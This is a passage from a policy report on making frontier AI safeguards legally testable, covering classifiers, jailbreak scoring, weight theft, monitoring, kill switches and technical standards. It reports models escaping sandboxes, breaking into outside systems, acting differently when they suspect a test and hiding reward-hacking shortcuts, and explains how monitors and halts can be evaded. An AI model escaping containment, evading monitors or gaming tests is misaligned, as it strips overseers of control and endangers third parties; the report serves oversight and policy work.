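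The split also makes the safeguards easier to test. An evaluator can give Fable and Mythos the same hacking tasks, and any difference in their results comes from the safeguards. In Anthropic's launch tests, for example, Fable's classifiers kept it from making any progress on tasks that involved attacking systems.

Still, tiered access depends on reliable identity checks. A criminal might steal a verified user's account or bribe an employee, and there is little public evidence on how often Anthropic's vetting would catch this. An auditor could test the vetting by reading a sample of applications, or by submitting false ones with the regulator's permission. Tiered access also disadvantages people who have a good reason for access but can't prove it quickly. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a hospital's security team in Kenya had to use a weaker model.

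### Monitoring accounts and staging the release

A classifier that looks at one exchange can miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. Monitoring software looks for such attacks across an account's history, or across many accounts that seem to belong to the same person. The developer can then warn the user, close the accounts or call the police.

Monitoring requires the developer to keep records, which reduces users' privacy. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had paid for immediate deletion. It said it would log every time an employee read the data. After customers objected, it designed a system that keeps their data on servers they control and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer's own staff review anything suspicious. That works if the culprit is one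 dishonest employee, but less well if the whole company is a front. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows another gap, since some verified security customers can keep immediate deletion until the new system is ready.

Outsiders can't assess a developer's monitoring by reading its policy, so the practical test is to covertly open accounts, use them in suspicious ways, and see how long the developer takes to notice.

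Staged release means starting with a few trusted users and admitting more as the evidence improves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Two months after the first release, it offered a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards. In the meantime, the first users could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

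A staged release gives defenders a head start, which helps more in cybersecurity, where they can repair software within days, than in biology, where developing a vaccine takes far longer. The head start is also temporary. Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. But outsiders can easily verify a staged release, because it leaves a record of dates and user lists.

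### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the model without its classifiers or account checks, and can remove its refusal training. The copy is also beyond the reach of any containment or shutdown system the developer has built. The usual yardstick for protection comes from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

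1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations;
5. the most capable states when the theft is a top priority.

These levels are a good model for a legal duty because they are defined by the attackers they should stop. A duty to use "strong encryption" might protect against an outsider but not an employee with the key, while a duty to reach level 3 clearly covers both.

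Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how much security each dangerous ability calls for. Anthropic has used them to explain what it can't do, since nobody can currently reach level 5. The EU's code of practice doesn't require a RAND level, but companies that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. California's SB 53 is less demanding and requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

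Reaching the higher security levels requires combining many measures, such as letting very few people handle the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If those machines can send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying the model out takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which gives security staff time to notice. These measures barely affect ordinary users, but they slow down the developer's researchers.

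Companies have kept their promises on model weight security less well than their other promises, so this area especially needs outside checks. A specialist team can test a developer's security by trying to break in. The team would have to keep the details secret but could publish the security level that the developer reached.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing any files. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts, and that its newest countermeasures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A duty to protect only the weights would not cover distillation, even though the copy can lack all of the original's safeguards.

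### Writing a testable duty for a classifier

A regulator couldn't enforce a law requiring developers to "use effective classifiers" until somebody defined "effective". The table gives one possible definition for cybersecurity, with illustrative numbers.

| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat | A skilled team with no inside help that knows every published way around safeguards |
| Minimum detection rate | The classifier blocks at least 99% of a secret set of dangerous requests, many of them disguised |
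| Maximum false-positive rate | It blocks at most 0.1% of harmless requests |
| Testing effort | Specialists independent of the developer spend 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none |
| Retest date | Every six months, before the classifier protects a more capable model, and within 14 days of a serious jailbreak |

The test needs an agreed list of dangerous requests, and Anthropic has published something close to one for cybersecurity, with requests sorted into four categories. One category is prohibited outright and includes making ransomware and sabotaging a water supply. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as writing exploits, which both authorized professionals and criminals do. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning public systems, and "benign use" includes fixing known flaws. A regulator could draw the dangerous test set from the two riskiest categories and the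 harmless set from the benign one. It could leave low-risk dual use out of both, because a developer could reasonably allow or block it.

As with clean test runs, 300 dangerous requests are enough to support the 99% detection rate if the classifier blocks them all. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below the 0.1% limit, the tester could send 100,000 harmless requests and allow no more than 83 blocks.

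Suppose the developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block about 10,000 harmless requests. If it detects 99% of dangerous requests, it would also block 990 of those and miss 10. Only about 9% of the blocked requests would be dangerous, so it would be unfair to close an account after a single block. If a person spent two minutes checking each blocked request, the developer would need about 46 reviewers working eight hours every day.

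The average block rate can also be low even when a few users are blocked often. If biologists send 1% of the requests and the classifier blocks 5% of their harmless ones, they lose about 5,000 requests a day, yet the developer can still meet the overall limit. The law should therefore set a separate limit for the professions most affected. It should also count requests rather than sessions. If the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, about 2% of sessions with 20 harmless requests would include at least one block.

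A detection rate of 99% is not enough by itself. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer suspends the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The duty should therefore cover monitoring too. The 1,000-hour search is meant to find techniques that work every time.

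The retest rule needs to define a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A regulator could require a retest at level 3 or above. A jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to what other available tools can do. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably have scored 0, yet the government restricted the model because of it. Someone other than the developer should assign the score.

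Comparing each jailbreak with other available tools can also weaken the duty over time. If a rival releases a model without safeguards that can find difficult flaws, a jailbreak that makes Fable find the same flaws scores lower. Blocking what anyone can get elsewhere achieves little, but this approach would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. A regulator could avoid this by comparing jailbreaks with a fixed list of tools and updating the list only after considering why dangerous new tools are available.

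### Open-weight models

Most of these duties can't work for a model that anyone can download. Users run it on their own computers, where they can switch off a classifier or undo the model's refusal training, and the developer can't see their accounts or withdraw the model. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that people can reverse current methods by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

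Filtering the training data lasts much longer, but the fine-tuning it has been tested against is inexpensive. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6.9 billion parameters on at most 300 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the usual rule of thumb. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip could finish in under nine hours, at a cost of about $17 if it rents for $2 an hour. Even for a model with 500 billion parameters, the cost would be about $1,250. Collecting the right text and knowing how to use it are more serious obstacles for an attacker. Filtering therefore protects better against novices than against trained biologists.

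A law can still require several things of an open-weight developer:

- Before release, the developer fine-tunes a copy to make it as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. If the result crosses a capability threshold, the developer doesn't publish the weights.
- It offers the model through its own servers for some months first, so that it can find dangerous uses while it can still withdraw access.
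- It filters the training data, and an independent tester measures how much text and effort it takes to restore the missing knowledge.
- It embeds a mark in the weights, which can help investigators trace a model after an attack, though a skilled user may be able to remove it.

The first of these is the strongest, and for the most capable models it could amount to a ban on open release. Opponents would reasonably object that open weights let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission and give smaller companies an alternative to a few large suppliers. But nobody can recall published weights, so the decision to release them must account for every later improvement in fine-tuning.

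### Whether the law should name specific safeguards

The main reason to name a safeguard in law is that a company can't then drop it by rewriting its safety plan. The June suspension also shows what can happen without a common rule, because the government had no agreed test of how serious a jailbreak was and chose a restriction that ended up cutting off every user.

The argument against naming specific safeguards in law is that a named safeguard can soon become the wrong one. Anthropic changed what Fable's classifiers block at least four times between June and November 2026. If a statute had fixed the June categories, Fable would still be unable to look for software flaws, and defenders would be worse off. A law that required classifiers without specifying how well they must work would also let a company install a poor one. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025)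 collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and found that even a common term like "red teaming", roughly attacking a system to test it, meant different things in different documents.

Dividing the work between statute and regulator, as with unintended access, would answer most of these objections. For each safeguard, the regulator would specify the type of attacker to test against, the pass mark and the retest date. A company could then replace its classifier with anything better that passed the same test. The statute should require weight security and account monitoring, because a developer that sells access to a dangerous model will still need both in five years, however the technology changes.

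## Mitigations against models acting outside their limits

Classifiers and identity checks protect against people who misuse a model, but they do much less when nobody asked for the harm, such as when a model breaks into an outside system because that is the quickest way to finish its task. A developer can reduce this danger by training the model to keep to its instructions, isolating it, limiting its permissions, monitoring it, and halting it when something goes wrong. If that isn't enough, the developer can pause training or withhold the model.

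OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains how one company combines these measures. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to release to customers, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Staff then use the model with much wider access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, they can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore depends more on the least proven safeguard, the model's own conduct, once many people are using the model.

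### Training for intended behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives full marks to an answer that the model copied from a hidden file, the model learns to look for hidden files, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on preventing models from exploiting loopholes in their training. They advise developers to check training data for such loopholes and to penalise models that exploit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model that loses marks for admitting to a shortcut may learn to take the shortcut without admitting it, which would make the shortcut harder to detect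 by monitoring the model's reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that good conduct in training carries over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. OpenAI also found that one cause of bad conduct in a model built to work for very long periods was weaker recall of its instructions as a task went on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that training to improve this recall kept the model within its limits for longer.

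On 20 September 2026, a research model reached the live internet during training, although its training already penalised that behaviour. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. A law that only required developers to penalise unauthorised access in training would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI would already have complied with it.

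A legal duty on alignment training should focus on measured behaviour. The regulator could require each developer to run a common set of tests and report how often the model exceeds its limits. Each new model would need its own tests, because models can behave very differently in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed a July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began an attack on a real software project in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

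### What the Mythos 5.2 sandbox test measured

Anthropic has published results from a test of this kind. It ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is meant to limit what a model can reach. The models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each one used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

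| Model | Scenarios with out-of-bounds access |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% took about five months and is far too large to be chance. Weaker hacking skills probably don't explain it either, since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. But the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is small enough to be chance. If each model attempted 1,800 independent scenarios once, the 95% confidence interval around 3.1% runs from about 2.3% to 3.9%.

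The test doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 would exceed its limits in ordinary work, where few tasks require an escape and the barriers should be stronger. With barriers as weak as those in the test, a model that goes out of bounds in 3.1% of tempting situations would meet the earlier illustrative limit of one unintended access in 50,000 tasks only if such situations arose in at most one task in 1,550. Mythos 5 would meet it only if they arose in at most one task in 19,500. A regulator would need to know how often real tasks create the temptation before it could use either percentage as a pass mark.

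Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, and Anthropic says this suspicion makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. As a hypothetical example, if a model suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and never broke the rules in those, an overall rule-breaking rate of 3.1% would mean that it broke them in 31% of the scenarios it took to be real.

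Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve this, because Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that models don't always say when they suspect a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model privately considered that it might be being tested. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with little supervision, where a false result would do the most damage.

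Anthropic also used internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings before it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about how the company reaches it. Anthropic presents each model's risk as a change from the previous model's. If each change looks small, the company can keep using an old argument that no longer applies to the current model. A regulator could address this by requiring a yearly assessment that does not rely on earlier conclusions.

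### Isolation and permissions

Isolation doesn't depend on the model behaving well. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and considers this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation.

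OpenAI found that prohibiting internet access does not guarantee that a model has none. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced tighter network isolation in August, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the September incident, a month later, the model found a gap in the restrictions. OpenAI had written a safety case for the work, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it.

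Permission limits reduce the damage a model can cause when its job requires some access. An AI agent that repairs billing software needs the billing code, but it doesn't need the payroll records or a password that opens every server. Its credentials can expire when the task ends. OpenAI has cut back "standing privileges", meaning access that an account keeps even when it isn't using it. An inspector can check these limits by listing the accounts a model can use and trying to open something those accounts shouldn't be able to open. However, the limits make agents get stuck more often, and an employee who approves hundreds of access requests a day may stop reading them.

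### Monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of its actions. Checking the whole sequence matters when a model works for days, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is substantial but not prohibitive.

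Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two measurements of how quickly OpenAI's system works. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The September result is better evidence because the replay tested the system on an incident that OpenAI already knew about and had expanded the system to address.

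Neither result shows how much the monitoring misses. To find out, a regulator could have a specialist team stage violations without warning the staff on duty. If the monitoring caught all 300 of 300 staged violations, the earlier arithmetic for clean test runs would suggest a miss rate below about 1%, but only for the kinds of violation the team had thought of.

### Halting a model

In September the alert came quickly, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Somebody shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

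OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room. Each research job has an identification number, and before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders a halt, the output ends within 35 seconds. Control Room doesn't rely on each researcher's code to obey the order, and it refuses all requests if it fails, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

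The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With detection as fast as in September, the whole process could take about 46 minutes: 15 minutes for detection, 30 minutes for review and 35 seconds for the shutdown. That would have been fast enough to prevent the July breach, but it would be too slow for a model that got into a hospital's server in ten minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system should halt the job first and staff should review the decision afterwards. OpenAI told Congress in September that it was working towards automatic shutdowns, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

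CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* identifies two further limits. OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second figure and no record of how often it has used the system or how many halts were false alarms. The halt also ends only the model's output. The research process around it, including any program the model had already started, may keep running, so a halt should also cut the job's network connections.

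### Pausing training or release

In 2023, before these incidents, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described developers setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause development or deployment if the agreed mitigations were not in place. OpenAI's rule for models at its "critical" level also applies during development, even if the company never plans to release them.

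On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It responded with a partial pause, announcing that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest security rules. The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, and lasted 11 days. Before ending it, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to attack the system again to look for others. The company also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

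So a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work at short notice, but it is less clear whether it would do so for six months with a rival about to overtake it. OpenAI chose when to pause and judged for itself whether it had met the conditions for resuming. Other developers didn't have to follow, and in August Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for laws that would slow every developer.

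A legal duty to pause needs a trigger that the developer can't reinterpret, such as confirmation that a model accessed an outsider's system during training or testing. The pause should cover every job that depends on the barrier that failed, and last until someone independent confirms the repair. A fixed pause of, for example, two weeks would be simpler, but it could be too short for a serious flaw and needlessly long for a trivial one. Because the trigger gives developers a reason not to look for break-ins, the law would also have to require monitoring.

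### A testable duty on unintended access

These measures can turn the Accord's promise into a duty that an inspector could check before any harm occurs:

> A frontier developer must train and test its models on systems with no live internet access. It may connect a system only after a named officer approves an exception in writing, stating the reason, the outside systems the model may reach and when the connection will end. The developer must log every exception and every outside connection in records that neither the model nor its operators can alter. It must be able to end any model's output and network access within 60 seconds of an order, and must demonstrate this in regular drills. Whenever a model is running, a named person on duty must have authority to give that order without anyone else's approval.

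The ban on live access applies only to training and testing, because many customers want a model that can use the web. The requirements for a halt and a person on duty apply at every stage. For staff and customer use, the developer would still need the list of approved systems from the earlier draft.

If an inspector finds a logged connection with no matching exception, the developer has broken the rule, even if the model did nothing with the access. The inspector shouldn't trust the log alone, since OpenAI believed in September that its model had no live access. A better check is to try to reach the internet from inside the system. The law should also keep exceptions from becoming routine, perhaps by requiring the developer to report the number of exceptions to the regulator every month.

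Congress is considering a looser version of the halt requirement. As Digital Trends describes it, the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July 2026, would require developers of particularly powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend or shut them down after certain incidents. OpenAI arguably had that ability in September but took 2.5 hours to use it. Adding a time limit and a drill would make the requirement much more useful. A 60-second limit leaves some room above the 35 seconds that OpenAI reports, and the regulator could shorten it later. Even in 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce another 3,500 tokens, enough for a few hundred lines of code.

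The drill should have two parts. In the technical part, software can cheaply start 300 harmless jobs every month, order each one to stop, and check that it stops in time. The human part begins with a realistic alert at an hour the staff don't expect, and measures how long the person on duty takes to decide. A company can't run the human part 300 times a year, and 12 successful runs would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 22%. These runs would still expose the kind of confusion that delayed the halt in September.

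Naming a person to stop a training run helps only if that person is free to do so. An employee may fear losing their job if they stop a run worth millions of dollars and the alarm proves false, so the law should protect anyone who orders a stop in good faith.

### Which measures are ready to mandate

| Measure | What an inspector can check | Ready to require? |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in training and testing | Attempts to connect from inside; the log of exceptions | Yes |
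| Narrow permissions | Which accounts the model can use and what they open | Yes for training; broader staff use needs more judgement |
| Halt on command | Results of drills | Yes |
| Monitoring | Whether it covers every relevant job; share of staged violations detected | Yes, with a pass mark to follow |
| Pause after a break-in | Trigger, dates and evidence of the repair | Yes |
| Training against unintended access | Test results for each model | Testing and reporting only |
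| Proof that a model's aims are as intended | No accepted test | No |

The last row differs from the others because testers can't directly observe a model's aims, only its behaviour. A model with the aims its developer intended may behave exactly like one that has learned what testers reward. Research on models' internal workings helps a little. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware of breaking the rules when it occasionally took reckless or destructive actions for a user. This finding is useful and fairly alarming, but detecting such awareness in particular cases is far from proving that a model has no unwanted aims. Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 in use and found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, which is reassuring, but only about the kinds of behaviour the monitors could recognise.

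OpenAI also accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. No honest developer could comply today with a law that demanded proof of a model's aims, and regulators could not refute the confident document that a less honest developer would submit. For now, the law can require developers to publish their evidence about a model's aims and forbid them from using it to justify relaxing containment.

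### Whether to forbid what nobody can make safe

A law limited to these verifiable measures would not address the hardest part of the problem, but some people think the law should go no further. The Institute for Security and Technology comes close to this view when it argues that control should depend less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation, all of which inspectors can check. The 2026 incidents also support this approach, since better isolation, monitoring or halting would have prevented or shortened them. A ban on any development that wasn't "safe" would require a test of safety, which nobody has.

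Others, such as Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, would forbid development that no known measure makes safe. The argument for a ban is that drills and attacks by current models show only that the barriers hold against current models. A much more capable model might find a way out that they could not, and if it copied itself to other computers, a halt order would no longer stop it. Even OpenAI now says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

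Much of this disagreement is about how bad the first serious failure would be. If it resembles the incidents of 2026, developers can repair the barriers and continue, and a ban would give up a lot for little extra safety. But if it could be irreversible, developers may not get a chance to learn from it. Nobody can tell which is the case by inspecting today's models, and that is a reason to be cautious about the largest jumps in capability.

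A conditional ban would address part of each side's concern. It would bar a developer from training a substantially more capable model until the developer had shown that its barriers held against its strongest existing model, with a safety margin. To measure that margin, testers could give the attacking models the full design of the barriers, then switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attack. If the model gets out whenever a single layer is missing, the developer isn't ready for a stronger model. An inspector could check this now. The test would work best for modest increases in capability, because results from one model provide little evidence about a far more capable one. The law would therefore also need to limit the size of each increase, and a developer that wanted a larger one would have to wait until someone found a way to show that it was safe.

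## Writing technical standards and giving them legal force

A law that requires a developer's barriers to hold needs a common test method. Otherwise the result will depend on the inspector, since one might attack the barriers for two days and find nothing while another gets past them after two months. Legislators rarely write such methods and instead leave them to technical standards. Committees of specialists write these standards, which aren't binding until a law, a contract or a court gives them force.

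### How a standard is made

In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, a standard typically begins as a proposal, and the members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start work. A working group of experts writes a draft, and the committee revises it until it reaches consensus, which ISO's rules define as general agreement without sustained opposition, not unanimity. The national bodies then comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO usually publishes the standard about three years after the proposal and reviews it at least every five years.

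A European standard that supports a law must go through several more steps, which the European Commission described in reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognised standards body, such as CEN or CENELEC, to write a standard for particular articles of the law. Experts draft it, anyone may comment during a public enquiry, and the national members vote. Commission officials then check the result against the law, using a checklist that includes whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect as a "harmonised standard". A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards.

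The first AI Act standard to complete this process took 41 months. The Commission requested it in May 2023, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The minimum standards that the White House Accord's signatories have promised for January 2027 will come much faster, but they are being written by the companies that have to follow them.

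### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and outsiders can't see who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that big technology companies dominate the committee and that its minutes are secret.

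The Commission answered that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. This is weak evidence of balance because the results are on a private platform, the Commission has no official figures, and an "independent" consultant may have clients among the companies that will use the standard. Seven Commission officials observe the work, but they have no vote and don't draft.

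The Commission's better argument is that companies have much of the technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards. It also points out that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every AI provider from the committee. Those are good reasons to let companies take part, but not to keep their names from the public. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness on 27 November.

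Money probably affects influence as much as seats do, because someone has to pay for an expert to attend meetings for years. The EU gives four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind. They still have some influence on JTC 21. The small-business organisation, for example, leads the working group for standards on risk management and quality management.

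### Four routes to legal force

The strongest way to give a standard legal force is the presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that a company may instead interpret the law for itself, but then it doesn't get this protection.

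Suppose a developer isolated its test network exactly as a harmonised standard described, but its model still broke into a hospital's server. The regulator would have to prove that the developer had violated the law despite following the standard. A weak standard can therefore be worse than none, because it protects the company that follows it. This is also why the committees' secrecy matters. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. In the Commission's view, neither ruling gives the public a right to see the committees' drafts and minutes.

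A statute can also refer to a standard directly, as many American states do when they make the National Electrical Code binding. The legislature must then choose between a fixed edition, which goes out of date, and the latest edition, which lets a private committee change the law. US federal regulations may incorporate only a fixed edition. Texas's 2025 AI law instead refers to the latest version of a generative AI risk profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law can protect a company that finds its own violation if the company substantially follows that profile. California's SB 53 gives standards even less force, requiring large developers only to describe how they incorporate them.

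A contract can make a standard binding without a new law. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard. A government that buys frontier models could require isolated test networks in the same way. But the hospital isn't a party to that contract, and a developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore the requirement.

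The last route is through the courts. When a victim sues for negligence, following a recognised standard is evidence that the defendant took reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway because a whole industry can fall behind what is reasonable. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse a break-in just by showing that its rivals also connected their hacking tests to the internet. A court can apply this principle only after the harm has happened, so it is a poor way to prevent catastrophes.

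### Following Article 55 down to the paperwork

The EU has gone furthest in turning a general duty about frontier models into detailed instructions. Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the models. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, breaks the duties into ten commitments, each with more specific "measures". The table shows how the chapter does this for the duty to mitigate risk, using the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

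| Level | What it requires | What it adds | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks | A binding legal duty | Almost everything |
| Commitment 5 | Apply appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life, so that the risks are acceptable | A goal, and coverage of development as well as sale | What counts as acceptable |
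| Measure 5.1 | Make the mitigations robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning | A way to fail, if attackers easily get past them | Which mitigations to use, and how robust is enough |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test how well the mitigations work, including under attack | Evidence | The tests and the pass mark |
| Model Report | Describe every mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1, and its limitations | A document that the EU's AI Office can check | How to explain weak results |

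The lower levels add a lot of procedure. The provider must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The provider can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version at once and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. But the Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release, so a provider can submit a poor report and release the model the same day.

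The report must include all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model broke out of its test environment in 1% of runs, five random samples would include a breakout only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05). The provider must also hand over any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The Office can ask for more samples, but it needs enough staff to recognize when it should.

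Much of the remaining discretion comes from the word "appropriate". The chapter's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what providers of these models accept as best. If every leading developer ran hacking tests on connected machines, one could argue that this was best practice. The chapter limits that argument by stating that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. Somebody still has to decide what the state of the art is, and the developers know most about it.

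The chapter doesn't clearly require signatories to prevent unintended access. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model, but the chapter's examples of safety mitigations don't include network isolation. Sandboxes appear among the security mitigations, as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights out. A sandbox could achieve that objective and still let the model reach a hospital's server. After the break-ins of 2026, the AI Office would have a strong case that "appropriate" safety mitigations must include isolation from outside systems, but an explicit requirement would be easier to enforce.

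The security provisions are more exact than the rest. Providers must protect their weights against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They must encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and check every six months who has access. Security engineers have agreed on such things for years, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how reliably a model must stay inside its sandbox.

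### Who wrote the code and who signed it

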